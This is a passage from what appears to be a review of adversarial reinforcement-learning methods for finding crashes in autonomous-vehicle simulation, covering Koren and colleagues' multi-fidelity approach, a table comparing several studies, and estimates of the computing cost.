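| No smoothing of the sensor readings | 112,000 | 18,600 | 44,800 |
| No simulated lidar | 100,000 | 6,330 | 135,000 |

The backward algorithm needed between 5% and 44% of the detailed steps. The collisions it found were also more likely under the pedestrian model. Starting from the policy already trained in the simpler simulator reduced the detailed steps further, to 6% in two of the cases, but sometimes found no collision. Koren and colleagues suspect that such a policy no longer varies its actions enough to explore. They advise trying the pretrained policy first and starting with an untrained one if that fails.

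The method saves time only if the simpler simulator is fast enough. In the third case, it used 130,600 steps in total, against 44,800 for learning from scratch, so it saves time only if a step in the simpler simulator takes less than about a quarter as long as a step in the detailed one. This condition is easy to meet when the detailed simulator renders images. In a demonstration on DriveSim, a detailed simulator made by NVIDIA, the method found a collision in 4,060 steps, which took 10 hours, or about nine seconds per step. At that speed, learning from scratch would have taken about four and a half days if it needed 44,800 steps, as it did in two of the other cases.

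The method saves computation but biases the search towards failures that the low-fidelity simulator can already produce. Testers usually use a detailed simulator to find the other failures, such as the lidar missing a pedestrian in the rain. Koren and colleagues accept this bias when searching for failures but warn that it could badly distort an estimate of the total crash rate. They also demonstrated the method with only one pedestrian and a test vehicle that followed the same simple braking rule throughout, even in DriveSim.

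ADV-0 reduces the simulation needed in another way, by scoring new paths against recordings of the test vehicle's recent drives. This takes little compute, but the recorded vehicle can't react to a new path.

### The main studies side by side

This table places the main experiments on the five scales, with the baseline each one used:

| Study | Adversaries at once | Choices for each | One run covers | Simulator | Test vehicles | Result against the baseline |
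|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer | 4, one acting per step | 7 | A turn at a T-junction | Motion only | 1 | Collisions in 22% of runs, against 3.3% with all disturbances equally likely |
| Feng and colleagues, failure search | 8 | 33 | 400 m of highway | Motion only | 1 | Crashes rose, while ordinary reinforcement learning got stuck |
| Feng and colleagues, crash rate | 1 | Attack or drive normally | Up to 25 km of highway | Motion only | 2 | 940 to 2,300 times fewer runs than ordinary traffic |
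| Feng and colleagues, track tests | 1 | Attack or drive normally | A 4 km lap or an urban route | Real car, simulated traffic | 1 | Over 100,000 times fewer runs than ordinary simplified traffic |
| Giamattei and colleagues | 1 car and 1 pedestrian | 17, shared | A short town route | CARLA, with sensors | 1 | Twice the collisions of random search on two routes, fewer on the third |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Varies | One action every 6 s | A town route | LGSVL, with sensors | 1 | 30% to 115% more collisions than DeepCollision |
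| Koren and colleagues | 1 pedestrian | Continuous | A pedestrian crossing | Cheap, then detailed | 1 | 5% to 44% of the detailed steps of learning from scratch |
| Liang and Zheng | 3 | 5 | One to three road sections | MetaDrive | 2 | Up to 136% more failures than separate learners |
| Humeniuk and colleagues | 1 | 5 | 40 steps of highway | Motion only | Several | 60–70% more failures with a genetic algorithm added |

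The experiment with the most adversaries used the simplest kind of simulator, and those with simulated sensors mostly controlled one or two road users. Wu and colleagues vary only the other vehicles because, they say, modelling every factor in the environment would take too much computing power. Studies with detailed simulators also tend to give adversaries coarse choices, which shorten the search but give up precise timing. For example, an adversary that acts every six seconds can't find a planner failure that occurs only when a car brakes half a second after cutting in.

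Adding machines speeds up a search only in proportion to their number. *Drivora* (2026), a testing platform that runs many copies of a simulator at once, completes almost twice as many scenarios when the number of copies doubles. But specifying one more manoeuvre in the eight-vehicle search multiplies the number of options by more than 10,000, so even 500 machines can't make up for the increase.

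By a rough calculation, combining the hardest settings would require many copies of the simulator. Feng and colleagues used 60,000 time steps for each update of the eight-vehicle network. At DriveSim's nine seconds per step, one update would take six days on one copy, or 18 minutes on 500 copies. But if the 60,000 steps were all critical ones, the simulator had to compute about 143 times as many, and each update would take about 43 hours on 500 copies. Training needs many updates. Hardware has become faster since 2021, but a tester would still want to run most of such a search in a simulator that needs less computation.
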